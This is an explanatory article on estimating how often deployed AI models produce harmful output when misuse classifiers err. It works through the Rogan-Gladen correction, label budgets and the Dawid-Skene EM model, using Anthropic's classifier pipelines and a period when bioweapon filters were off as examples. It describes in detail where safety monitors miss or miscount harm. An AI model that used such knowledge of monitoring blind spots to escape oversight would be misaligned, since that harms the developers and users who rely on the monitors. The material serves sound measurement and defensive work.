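# Estimating how often deployed AI models produce harmful output when the classifier that counts it makes mistakes: the Dawid-Skene model and human audits

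## What is being counted, and why is a classifier's raw count misleading?

Companies that offer AI models to the public use programs called *classifiers* to check conversations for misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a weapon. A classifier takes in a piece of text and outputs a label, here "harmful" or "harmless". There are millions of these texts, far more than people could read, so companies get most of their information about how often harmful output occurs from classifiers. Classifiers make mistakes, and when harmful output is rare, their false alarms can outnumber their correct detections many times over. Statisticians face the same problem in medicine when they use an imperfect blood test to estimate how common a disease is. One way to learn how often a classifier errs is a human audit, in which people read a sample of outputs. Another is the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical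 method from 1979 that estimates the error rates of several fallible raters (people or programs that label outputs) from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements.

On live traffic, some classifiers can stop a response before it reaches the user. Others run afterwards and pass suspicious conversations to staff. Many are language models, and a *prompted* classifier is a general-purpose model with instructions to judge a text. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses two classifiers in sequence for blocking. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. The second uses more compute, is more accurate, and checks only what the first one flags. The first can flag a good deal of innocent text because its false alarms don't block a response by themselves. The number of flags therefore differs between the two stages.

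Developers need to compare the rate of harmful output before and after a change to find out whether the change worked. Anthropic, for example, describes using flagged outputs to update the reward models it trains with, or to adjust the standing instructions of models already in use. Collections of selected cases don't provide this rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, but the company cautions that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Regulators need the same rate to find out whether one company's model does more damage than another's, or whether a rule changed anything, but they have less access to the data.

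### The quantity to be estimated

That rate is the *prevalence* of harmful output, written θ (theta), which is the share of all model outputs in a stated body of traffic that are harmful. An output is harmful if it gives real help with misuse, as the developer's written policy defines it. An output's *true state* is whether it is harmful. Nobody observes the true state directly, so people and programs can only form judgements about it.

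If a user asks for working ransomware and the model declines, the request was harmful but the response was not, so it does not count under this definition. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise judges the response by whether it makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. Classifiers do not automatically separate harmful requests from harmful responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well five classifiers predict the safety of the interaction rather than the harmfulness of the prompt. Before further training, they scored between 0.11 and 0.60 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are correct. After training on the paper's own labelled examples, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Some of that gain presumably came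 from learning to judge the interaction rather than the prompt.

The rate also depends on the unit being counted. If a conversation has twenty responses and one of them is harmful, the rate is 5% by response and 100% by conversation. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026) that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems traced more than 100,000 serious violations concerning child abuse to a single API customer, meaning a customer whose own software calls the model. All those violations would add only one to a count of customers. Some misuse does not show in any single response. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for spotting misuse spread across many requests. A count by response could be zero if someone splits an attack into forty innocuous questions. The example below counts responses, but the arithmetic would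 be the same for conversations.

A harm rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes three samples of about 250,000 conversations each, which the company analysed for outside researchers. The samples included individual subscribers and free users but left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. A harm rate from such a sample would apply only to consumer accounts, and would miss an API customer's violations even if there were 100,000 of them. A developer will also have trouble counting conversations from "zero-retention" customers, whom the tool that Kovacs describes serves, because their conversation data stays in their own cloud.

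Those exclusions are deliberate, but traffic can also go unchecked by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic had not known about, drawing on the company's *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give human feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anyone checking the logs for those eleven months would have found no flags from these platforms and could easily have concluded that there was no harm.

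Anthropic afterwards ran one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human turn from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour as a test), and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff then read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. None showed clear misuse of a worrying kind, though a few were potentially dual-use. This is decent evidence about the flagged transcripts but weaker evidence about everything else, because the scan covered what people typed, not what the model answered, and reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal harmful ones that the scan missed. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million would not give a rate either, since the first figure counts transcripts and the second counts exchanges. Anthropic concluded that "other, similar issues unknown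 to us" had become more likely.

### Two error rates and a running example

Even when the developer has settled all of this and every response in the denominator passes through the classifier, the classifier can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Its *confusion matrix* gives the probability of each label (flagged or not flagged) for each true state (harmful or harmless). The two probabilities for each state add up to one, so two numbers determine the whole matrix. These are the *sensitivity*, the probability that the classifier flags a harmful output (machine-learning papers call it recall), and the *false-positive rate*, the probability that it flags a harmless one. *Specificity* is one minus the false-positive rate.

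Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, so θ is 0.1%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful responses | Harmless responses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (90%) | 9,990 (1%) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (10%) | 989,010 (99%) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *flag rate*, p, is the share of outputs that the classifier marks as harmful. It is made up of the true finds and the false alarms:

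p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate = 0.0009 + 0.00999 = 1.089%

A company that published this figure as its harm rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of almost eleven. The *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The rest are false alarms, even though the classifier judges 99% of harmless responses correctly. Harmless responses are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of harmful responses it catches.

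The flag rate is a poor guide to trends because it isn't always too high by the same factor. If the number of harmful responses doubled to 2,000, the flags would rise by only 8%, to 1,800 + 9,980 = 11,780. If there were no harmful responses, there would still be 10,000 flags. If the number of harmful responses stayed the same but the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, there would be 999 more flags, which is more than the 890 added by doubling the harm. Such a rise could happen because a security firm signed up and its engineers ask all day about defending networks.

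Developers also change classifiers' error rates deliberately. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around what its classifiers block. A wider margin blocks more benign requests and gives more assurance of catching harmful ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a comparison of blocked requests across those models would partly measure the change in margin. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier blocking system, but that figure alone doesn't show what share of the refused exchanges were harmful.

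Precision depends on prevalence, while the two error rates by definition do not. The classifier in the example would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful, but it has a precision of 8% on the live traffic. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports even lower precision in the monitoring of MagicSchool, a suite of AI tools for schools, where language models judge outputs for student safety, tone and other qualities. Only 0.6% of flags were right, about one in 170. Precision rose to 49% after the team required repeated runs of a judge to agree unanimously before a flag counted, chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, and softened the criteria. To check whether these changes caused missed failures, the team tested the new configuration on a synthetic set of egregious failures, and it caught them all. That result is reassuring about the worst cases, but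 it does not show how many ordinary failures are now missed. Softer criteria also change what counts as a failure, so the two precision figures do not measure quite the same thing.

The wording of the question given to a classifier can also cause false positives. Anthropic warns users of its research data that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small, so the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The remedy is to let the model answer "nothing notable".

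Organisations seldom publish their classifiers' error rates. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, credit OpenAI with doing so for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. They argue that organisations need such figures to set detection thresholds and decide when to bring in human review. The classifier caught about 61% of the positive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. A single sensitivity figure can therefore be an average of very different detection rates.

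### A figure from practice

For text, Anthropic published figures in October 2026 for a method it calls self-assessment, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. This adds less than 2% to the computing, according to 凤凰网, because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with many serious ones to the safety team. Each flag applies to a whole conversation and concerns the request, so counting harmful outputs would require excluding refusals, which are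 also identified by Claude's own judgement.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 against a stronger prompted classifier. It caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, and they put its false-positive rate at 1%. Because the 78% is measured against another classifier's flags, it may differ from the true sensitivity. Suppose the reference were the classifier in the running example, which flags 10,890 responses, only 900 of them harmful. A system that recovers 78% of the flagged responses misses about 2,396. Those could include all 900 harmful responses or none, so the counts alone allow a true sensitivity anywhere from zero to 100%. The 94% makes a sensitivity near zero hard to believe, provided that the high-priority label tracks real severity.

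According to 凤凰网, Anthropic taught a model self-assessment using examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded it for, among other things, giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. The trained model is therefore likely to miss whatever the stronger model cannot recognise, and checking it against the stronger model or a closely related one would not reveal those misses.

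As for the 1%, neither the summary by Zhang and colleagues nor the account in 凤凰网 defines which conversations counted as harmless. If people read them and decided, the 1% estimates the real false-positive rate, give or take the readers' own mistakes. If Anthropic used a collection of known benign conversations, the figure holds for that collection, which may contain fewer awkward cases than live traffic. The reading that sits most naturally beside the 78% is that "harmless" meant "not flagged by the stronger classifier". In the running example, 1% of the 989,110 unflagged responses is 9,891, and the 8,494 flags that both systems share bring the total to 18,385. At most 1,000 of those can be harmful. The true false-positive rate would then be at least 1.74%, and the precision at most 5.4%. The gap opens because a harmless response that both systems flag goes down as a success. (The error rates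 are the example's, not Anthropic's; the point is how far a rate can shift with its yardstick.)

A developer who knew a classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate could correct the flag rate with simple algebra. Measuring those rates requires comparing the classifier's labels with the true states, but the developer has only stand-ins for these: labels from a stronger model or a human auditor, both of which are sometimes wrong. The developer therefore has to estimate the classifier's error rates without any rater who is certain to be right.

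## How does a known error rate correct the count?

If people label a sample of outputs correctly, a developer can compare their labels with the classifier's and work out how often the classifier errs. Such a sample, in which every output has both a human and a classifier label, is a *calibration set*. Suppose for now that the human labels are always right. Write s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. The earlier formula for the flag rate then reads

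p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f = f + θ × (s − f)

and the prevalence θ is the only unknown left. Solving for it gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the *Rogan-Gladen correction*. The subtraction removes the flags that the classifier would raise if all the traffic were harmless. The division makes up for the harmful outputs that the classifier misses. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the flag rate of 1.089% becomes (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true rate of harmful output.

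The denominator, s − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. When it is 0, the formula divides by zero, and no correction is possible because the flags carry no information about harm.

The calibration set doesn't need the same share of harmful outputs as the live traffic, so a developer can add extra harmful examples when harm is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect, where the algebra is the same. They held the share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while three other ways of using the calibration data did not. One of those applies the calibration set's precision to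 the live flags. In the running example, applying the 99% precision from a half-harmful set to the 10,890 live flags would give about 10,770 harmful responses instead of 1,000. The Rogan-Gladen correction still assumes that s and f are the same in both sets, which can fail if they change with the content.

### What a wrong error rate does

Here is what happens to the running example if the developer has one of the two rates slightly, or even badly, wrong.

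| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Calculation (in %) | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (true) | 1.0% (true) | 0.089 / 89 | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.289 / 89.2 | 0.32% |
| 90% | 1.2% | −0.111 / 88.8 | −0.13% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.089 / 79 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.089 / 49 | 0.18% |

Understating the false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points triples the estimate, and overstating it by the same amount makes the estimate negative. An error of 40 points in the sensitivity changes the estimate less. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a study of statistical models for prevalence, likewise calls specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) the limiting factor when prevalence is low.

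A developer can replace a negative estimate with zero, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists this kind of clipping among the standard remedies. Clipping brings the estimate into the possible range but doesn't make it accurate. The −0.13% is a sign that something is wrong with the calibration, and publishing "0%" would hide that sign.

The correction matters much less for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. It flagged 26.1% of skills, and the correction raised that figure only to 26.5%. The change was small mainly because missed vulnerabilities (4.6% of all skills) nearly cancelled false alarms (4.3%), although the paper attributes it to the high specificity. The errors cancel exactly when θ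 = f / (f + 1 − s), which is 25% for that classifier. The raw count is too high when the prevalence is below that point and too low when it is above. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same classifier would flag 5.9% of skills, 59 times the true share. The errors of the running example's classifier cancel at 9%, which is higher than any plausible rate of harmful output, so its raw count will be too high.

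Every day, the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model to label a sample of content and estimates what share of users' views go to content that violates its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positives false. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the running example, it is 92% of the measured prevalence. The rule is sensible, but checking it takes a lot of labels. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to stay below 0.01% for the figure to go uncorrected, and a developer would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000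 harmless outputs to be 95% confident that it does.

### Several categories of harm

Usage policies usually distinguish several kinds of harm, and a classifier can confuse one with another. The correction then uses the whole confusion matrix, C, which now has a row for each label and a column for each true category. If **p** is the list of observed label shares and **θ** the list of true shares, then **p** = C**θ**, and so

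**θ** = C⁻¹**p**

With two categories, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula again. Suppose that the 0.1% of responses that are harmful in the running example are half phishing and half investment fraud, and that the classifier behaves as follows.

| Label given | Truly harmless | Truly phishing | Truly fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Phishing | 0.5% | 60% | 35% |
| Fraud | 0.5% | 30% | 55% |

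The classifier still flags 90% of harmful and 1% of harmless responses, but it is poor at telling phishing from fraud. It labels 0.547% of responses as phishing and 0.542% as fraud, and inverting the matrix returns the true 0.05% for each. If the developer believes the classifier labels 0.48% of harmless responses as phishing, when the true figure is 0.5%, the estimate for phishing doubles to 0.10% and the one for fraud falls to 0.02%. The estimated total is less affected, at 0.12% instead of the true 0.10%.

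The matrix's eigenvalues explain the difference. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular pattern, and inverting the matrix divides the pattern by that factor. The eigenvalues here are 1, 0.89 and 0.25. The second, Youden's J, applies to the split between harmful and harmless. The third applies to the split between phishing and fraud, so the inverse multiplies any error in that split by four. If the classifier couldn't tell phishing from fraud at all, the third eigenvalue would be zero and the matrix would have no inverse.

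*Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) shows that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the error rate in the worst category. The inverse therefore exists whenever the classifier labels more than half of each category correctly, but it can be unstable if ρ is close to one half.

Lee and colleagues simulated the matrix correction with six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", on 1,000 items with 200 for calibration. The true count for "weak accept" was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate from 312 to 265. It barely helped for "weak reject", where the true count was 300 and the estimate went from 322 to 280. The correction also raised the standard error for "weak accept" from 2.4 to 11.8. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, because each extra category adds error rates to estimate. For a developer whose harm categories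 are all rare, that may mean correcting only the total.

### How uncertain is the corrected count?

The developer only has estimates of p, s and f, each from a finite sample. Suppose that the classifier labels n outputs, and that the calibration set contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

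Each term is the variance of one estimated share, multiplied by the square of how much θ changes per unit change in that share. A small error in f moves the estimate by (1 − θ)/(s − f) times as much, and a small error in s moves it by θ/(s − f) times as much. In the running example these factors are 1.12 and 0.0011, so an error in the false-positive rate f moves the estimate about a thousand times as far as an equal error in s. The formula requires the traffic sample and the calibration set to be independent and J to be nonzero, conditions that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets.

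The obvious 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does badly in small samples, where a classifier might make no errors at all by luck. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group, and about two of each to the traffic sample, before computing the estimate and its variance. They also shift the centre of the interval by

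2 × 1.96² × [ θ × s(1 − s)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ) × f(1 − f)/(m₀ + 2) ]

and cut off whatever falls below 0 or above 1.

Suppose people label 2,000 outputs from the running example as harmless and 100 as harmful, and the classifier flags 20 of the harmless ones and 90 of the harmful ones, exactly as expected. The interval for the true rate of harmful output then runs from 0 to 0.55%. That rules out the raw figure of 1.089%, but the interval is too wide to show whether a safety measure had halved the rate.

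In 10,000 simulated repetitions, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 calibration labels, the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw count almost never did, except at a few values of θ. A second test estimated how often each of six models wins in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a tenth of the votes used for calibration, the intervals covered the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is tolerable for a win rate but far too imprecise for a harm rate of 0.1%.

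With very few labels, the correction can be worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 epidemiological result that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the raw one. In the running example, the corrected estimate has the higher error when there are fewer than about 130 harmless labels, ignoring clipping. Above that number, even a crude correction helps because the raw count is so wrong.

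Fiedler's larger worry is that a classifier's error rates can differ between models, which distorts comparisons if the same rates are used for both. Fiedler had two language models judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When the two models shared one set of error rates, in one case the interval for their difference lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, so the better model appeared worse. A developer in the running example could make a similar mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1.1% of a new model's harmless answers and the developer corrects with the old rate of 1.0%, the estimated prevalence would double to 0.21% even though the true prevalence hadn't changed.

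### Rare harm and the label budget

How many labels would a useful estimate take? Suppose the developer wants a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the true prevalence. As a proportion that is 0.0002, and its square is 4 × 10⁻⁸. Assume that the flag rate and the sensitivity are known exactly, so that only the false-positive term remains:

0.999² × 0.01 × 0.99 / (m₀ × 0.89²) = 4 × 10⁻⁸

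m₀ = 0.00988 / (0.7921 × 4 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 312,000

So people would have to read and label about 310,000 harmless outputs. Even this is optimistic. If the flag rate comes from a sample of one million responses, its own sampling error uses up a third of the permitted variance, and the requirement rises to about 470,000. The harmful labels are a small matter by comparison, since 100 of them keep the contribution from the sensitivity to 0.003 percentage points. (Finding 100 is another matter. At this prevalence, people would have to read about 100,000 random outputs.)

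The developer could also ignore the classifier, have people read a random sample of outputs, and count the harmful ones. The variance of that estimate is θ(1 − θ)/m, so the same precision takes 0.000999 / (4 × 10⁻⁸), or about 25,000 outputs. Using the classifier with this correction therefore takes over twelve times as much reading as doing without it, because the correction requires measuring a false-positive rate of 1% precisely enough to detect the 0.1% of harm on top of it, whereas a human reader counts the harm directly.

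Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does beat human reading alone. With unlimited classifier labels and a large calibration set drawn at random, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ) × f(1 − f) + θ × s(1 − s) ] / (s − f)²

In the running example, the left side of the condition is 0.0010 and the right side is 0.0126. The classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07% before the correction was worthwhile. The condition is easier to meet for common events. At a prevalence of 50%, a classifier that is equally good on both classes needs an accuracy of about 85%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

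A developer who uses the correction anyway can at least choose how to divide the labels. Lee and colleagues' rule, for a classifier with low error rates, is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( f / (1 − s) )

The developer first labels a few outputs of each class, say ten, to get rough values of f and s, then divides the remaining labels in this ratio. In the running example, the rule gives 29 harmless outputs for each harmful one, while minimising the variance formula directly gives 331. They differ because the rule uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence, and here the flag rate is about eleven times the prevalence. Even so, the rule makes the calibration part of the interval only about 1.4% longer than at the optimum, whereas an equal split would make it about 41% longer.

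### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

The Rogan-Gladen correction takes s and f from the calibration set and ignores what that set reveals about prevalence. If people draw it at random from the traffic, the share of harmful outputs in it is itself an estimate of θ. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three quantities together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Let n₁₁ be the number of harmful outputs in the labelled set that the classifier flagged, n₁₀ the harmful ones it missed, n₀₁ the harmless ones it flagged and n₀₀ the harmless ones it passed. Outside that set, the classifier flagged N₁ outputs and passed N₀. The log-likelihood is

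n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + N₁ log(p) + N₀ log(1 − p)

where p = f + θ(s − f), as before. Shen and colleagues' addition is to keep s and f within intervals while maximising this. They start from a uniform prior (every error rate equally likely beforehand), update it with the labelled set, and take the range that then holds 75% of the probability. With few labels the intervals are wide and constrain little, and they narrow as labels accumulate.

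The constraint reduces variance but adds some bias, because an interval that holds 75% of the probability will fairly often exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues show that when constraints are fixed at slightly wrong values, the bias doesn't shrink with more data, so the unconstrained version eventually becomes more accurate. They also show that the bias from a given error in s is θ/(1 − θ) times the bias from the same error in f. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that ratio is 1 to 999, so a developer should be most concerned about the interval for the false-positive rate.

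The team tested the method on a collection of toxic comments and on unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than the best existing methods achieved. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately for each group. This cut the mean squared error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers. Both versions helped most when human labels were scarce. The proofs assume fixed constraints, so they don't cover intervals built from the same labels that enter the likelihood.

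These gains are modest, and their formulas suggest why rare harm remains hard to measure. Without constraints, classifier labels can reduce the variance of a purely human estimate by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two kinds of label. In the running example this is 7%, so the developer would need to read about 23,000 outputs instead of 25,000. Knowing the error rates exactly would help far more. With 25,000 human labels and a million classifier labels, it would cut the variance to about a quarter. But those 25,000 human labels only narrow the false-positive rate to between about 0.93% and 1.07% (the 75% interval). In the Rogan-Gladen formula, that range alone gives prevalences from 0.02% to 0.18%, so the developer would have to learn the error rates from another source.

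### Classifiers that miss most of what they look for

When the event is common and the classifier insensitive, the correction raises the count, and the result depends heavily on the sensitivity estimate. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested whether language models express authoritarian attitudes. It counted an open-ended answer to a survey statement as authoritarian only if three judge models agreed. Against 200 human-labelled answers, this panel had a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 3%. J is therefore 0.35, and the correction nearly triples what remains after subtracting the false-positive rate. For the model EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. That estimate corresponds to a flag rate of roughly 21%. If the panel's true sensitivity were also 21%, the same flag rate would mean that every answer was authoritarian.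 The team rightly resampled the human-labelled answers along with the models' responses, so the wide interval includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

The same audit also used realistic writing requests, where authoritarian answers were rare and several models had corrected rates of around 1%. The judge for these requests had a sensitivity of 58% and a reported false-positive rate of 0.00. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would also round to 0.00, but correcting for it would lower a 1% estimate to about 0.3%. The team measured the false-positive rate on a fifth of 296 labelled responses, which is too few to distinguish 0.4% from zero.

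The correction cannot reveal missed harm if the classifier flags nothing. With p = 0, the numerator of the formula is −f, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic check on the conversations of an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check flagged a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the language model that judged quality. In a larger set of 220 conversations, that model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of the notes affected the check's result.

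In the paper's example of a check that does flag something, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough guide because the team assumed the specificity and took the sensitivity from recurring patterns of defects rather than individual turns of conversation.

If a check's sensitivity is known, a count of zero flags can put an upper limit on the defect rate. With a sensitivity of 90%, no flags in 100 conversations would put the defect rate below about 3.3%, with 95% confidence. But the sensitivity can't be estimated from the lack of flags, because a good check on a good agent would produce no flags, and so would a disconnected check on a bad agent. For the coffee agent, human review found that the check had caught none of the 23 defects, which puts its sensitivity between zero and 14%. If the sensitivity is zero, the lack of flags is consistent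 with any defect rate.

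## How does the Dawid-Skene model estimate error rates without a true label?

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented the model as a way to study errors in medical records. Clinicians who assess the same patient can record different things, and often nobody can find out afterwards who was right. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate each clinician's error rates even in those cases.

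Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalysed an example from Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Five anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery from 1 to 4. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart. Without any correct grades to compare with, the model estimated that this anaesthetist gives grade 1 to 86% of the patients whose true grade is 1. It also left almost no doubt about the grade of 40 of the 45 patients.

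### The model and its likelihood

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every output has a hidden true state, harmful or not, and that a share θ of outputs are harmful. Each rater j has its own sensitivity s_j and false-positive rate f_j. The model also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true state is known, one rater's label gives no information about another's.

Take two classifiers, A and B, and a human auditor, H. The probability that both classifiers flag an output and the auditor passes it is

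θ × s_A × s_B × (1 − s_H) + (1 − θ) × f_A × f_B × (1 − f_H)

The first term covers harmful outputs and the second harmless ones. Conditional independence is what allows the multiplication within each term. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of such sums over all outputs. Write y_ij = 1 if rater j flags output i, and 0 otherwise:

L = ∏ᵢ [ θ ∏ⱼ s_j^(y_ij) (1 − s_j)^(1 − y_ij) + (1 − θ) ∏ⱼ f_j^(y_ij) (1 − f_j)^(1 − y_ij) ]

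With more than two categories, the bracket has one term for each category, and each rater has a full confusion matrix. The estimates are the values of θ and the error rates that maximize L.

Giving each rater two rates instead of a single accuracy score matters when raters tend to make different kinds of errors. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. Four dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth and less good at recognising decay, while the fifth was better at recognising decay. In 789 cases, only the fifth dentist saw decay.

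### One round by hand

If the true states were known, the error rates would be a matter of counting. If the error rates were known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability that each output is harmful. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the true states and alternates between these two calculations:

1. Guess each output's state by majority vote, then count to get θ and each rater's s and f.
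2. For each output, compute the probability q that it is harmful. This is the harmful term in the bracket above divided by the sum of both terms.
3. Count again with fractions. The new θ is the average of q. The new s_j is the sum of q over the outputs that rater j flagged, divided by the sum of q over all outputs. The new f_j is the same with 1 − q in place of q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

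The table below shows this method applied to 1,000 invented outputs, of which 200 are harmful, so the estimates can be compared with the true values. Harm is far more common here than in real traffic, to keep the numbers readable. The algorithm uses only the first four columns.

| A | B | Auditor | Outputs | Majority vote | Probability harmful (q) | Expected harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
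| flag | flag | flag | 109 | harmful | 99.6% | 108.5 |
| flag | flag | pass | 55 | harmful | 76.0% | 41.8 |
| flag | pass | flag | 36 | harmful | 79.7% | 28.7 |
| pass | flag | flag | 15 | harmful | 83.8% | 12.6 |
| flag | pass | pass | 180 | harmless | 5.1% | 9.2 |
| pass | flag | pass | 61 | harmless | 6.6% | 4.0 |
| pass | pass | flag | 30 | harmless | 8.1% | 2.4 |
| pass | pass | pass | 514 | harmless | 0.1% | 0.6 |

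The majority vote labels 215 of the 1,000 outputs harmful, so θ, the estimated share of harmful outputs, starts at 21.5%. Classifier A flagged 200 of those 215, for an estimated sensitivity of 93.0%, and 180 of the other 785, for an estimated false-positive rate of 22.9%. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 7.8% for classifier B, and 74.4% and 3.8% for the auditor.

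Step 2 for the second row, where both classifiers flag and the auditor passes, goes like this:

harmful: 0.215 × 0.930 × 0.833 × 0.256 = 0.0426

harmless: 0.785 × 0.229 × 0.078 × 0.962 = 0.0135

q = 0.0426 / (0.0426 + 0.0135) = 76%

The 55 outputs in that row therefore count as 41.8 harmful and 13.2 harmless. The last column adds up to 207.8, so the new θ is 20.8%. Classifier A flagged 188.2 of the 207.8, which makes its new sensitivity 90.6%.

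| | Majority-vote start | After one round | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 21.5% | 20.8% | 20% |
| A: sensitivity / false-positive rate | 93.0% / 22.9% | 90.6% / 24.2% | 90% / 25% |
| B: sensitivity / false-positive rate | 83.3% / 7.8% | 80.3% / 9.2% | 80% / 10% |
| Auditor: sensitivity / false-positive rate | 74.4% / 3.8% | 73.2% / 4.8% | 75% / 5% |

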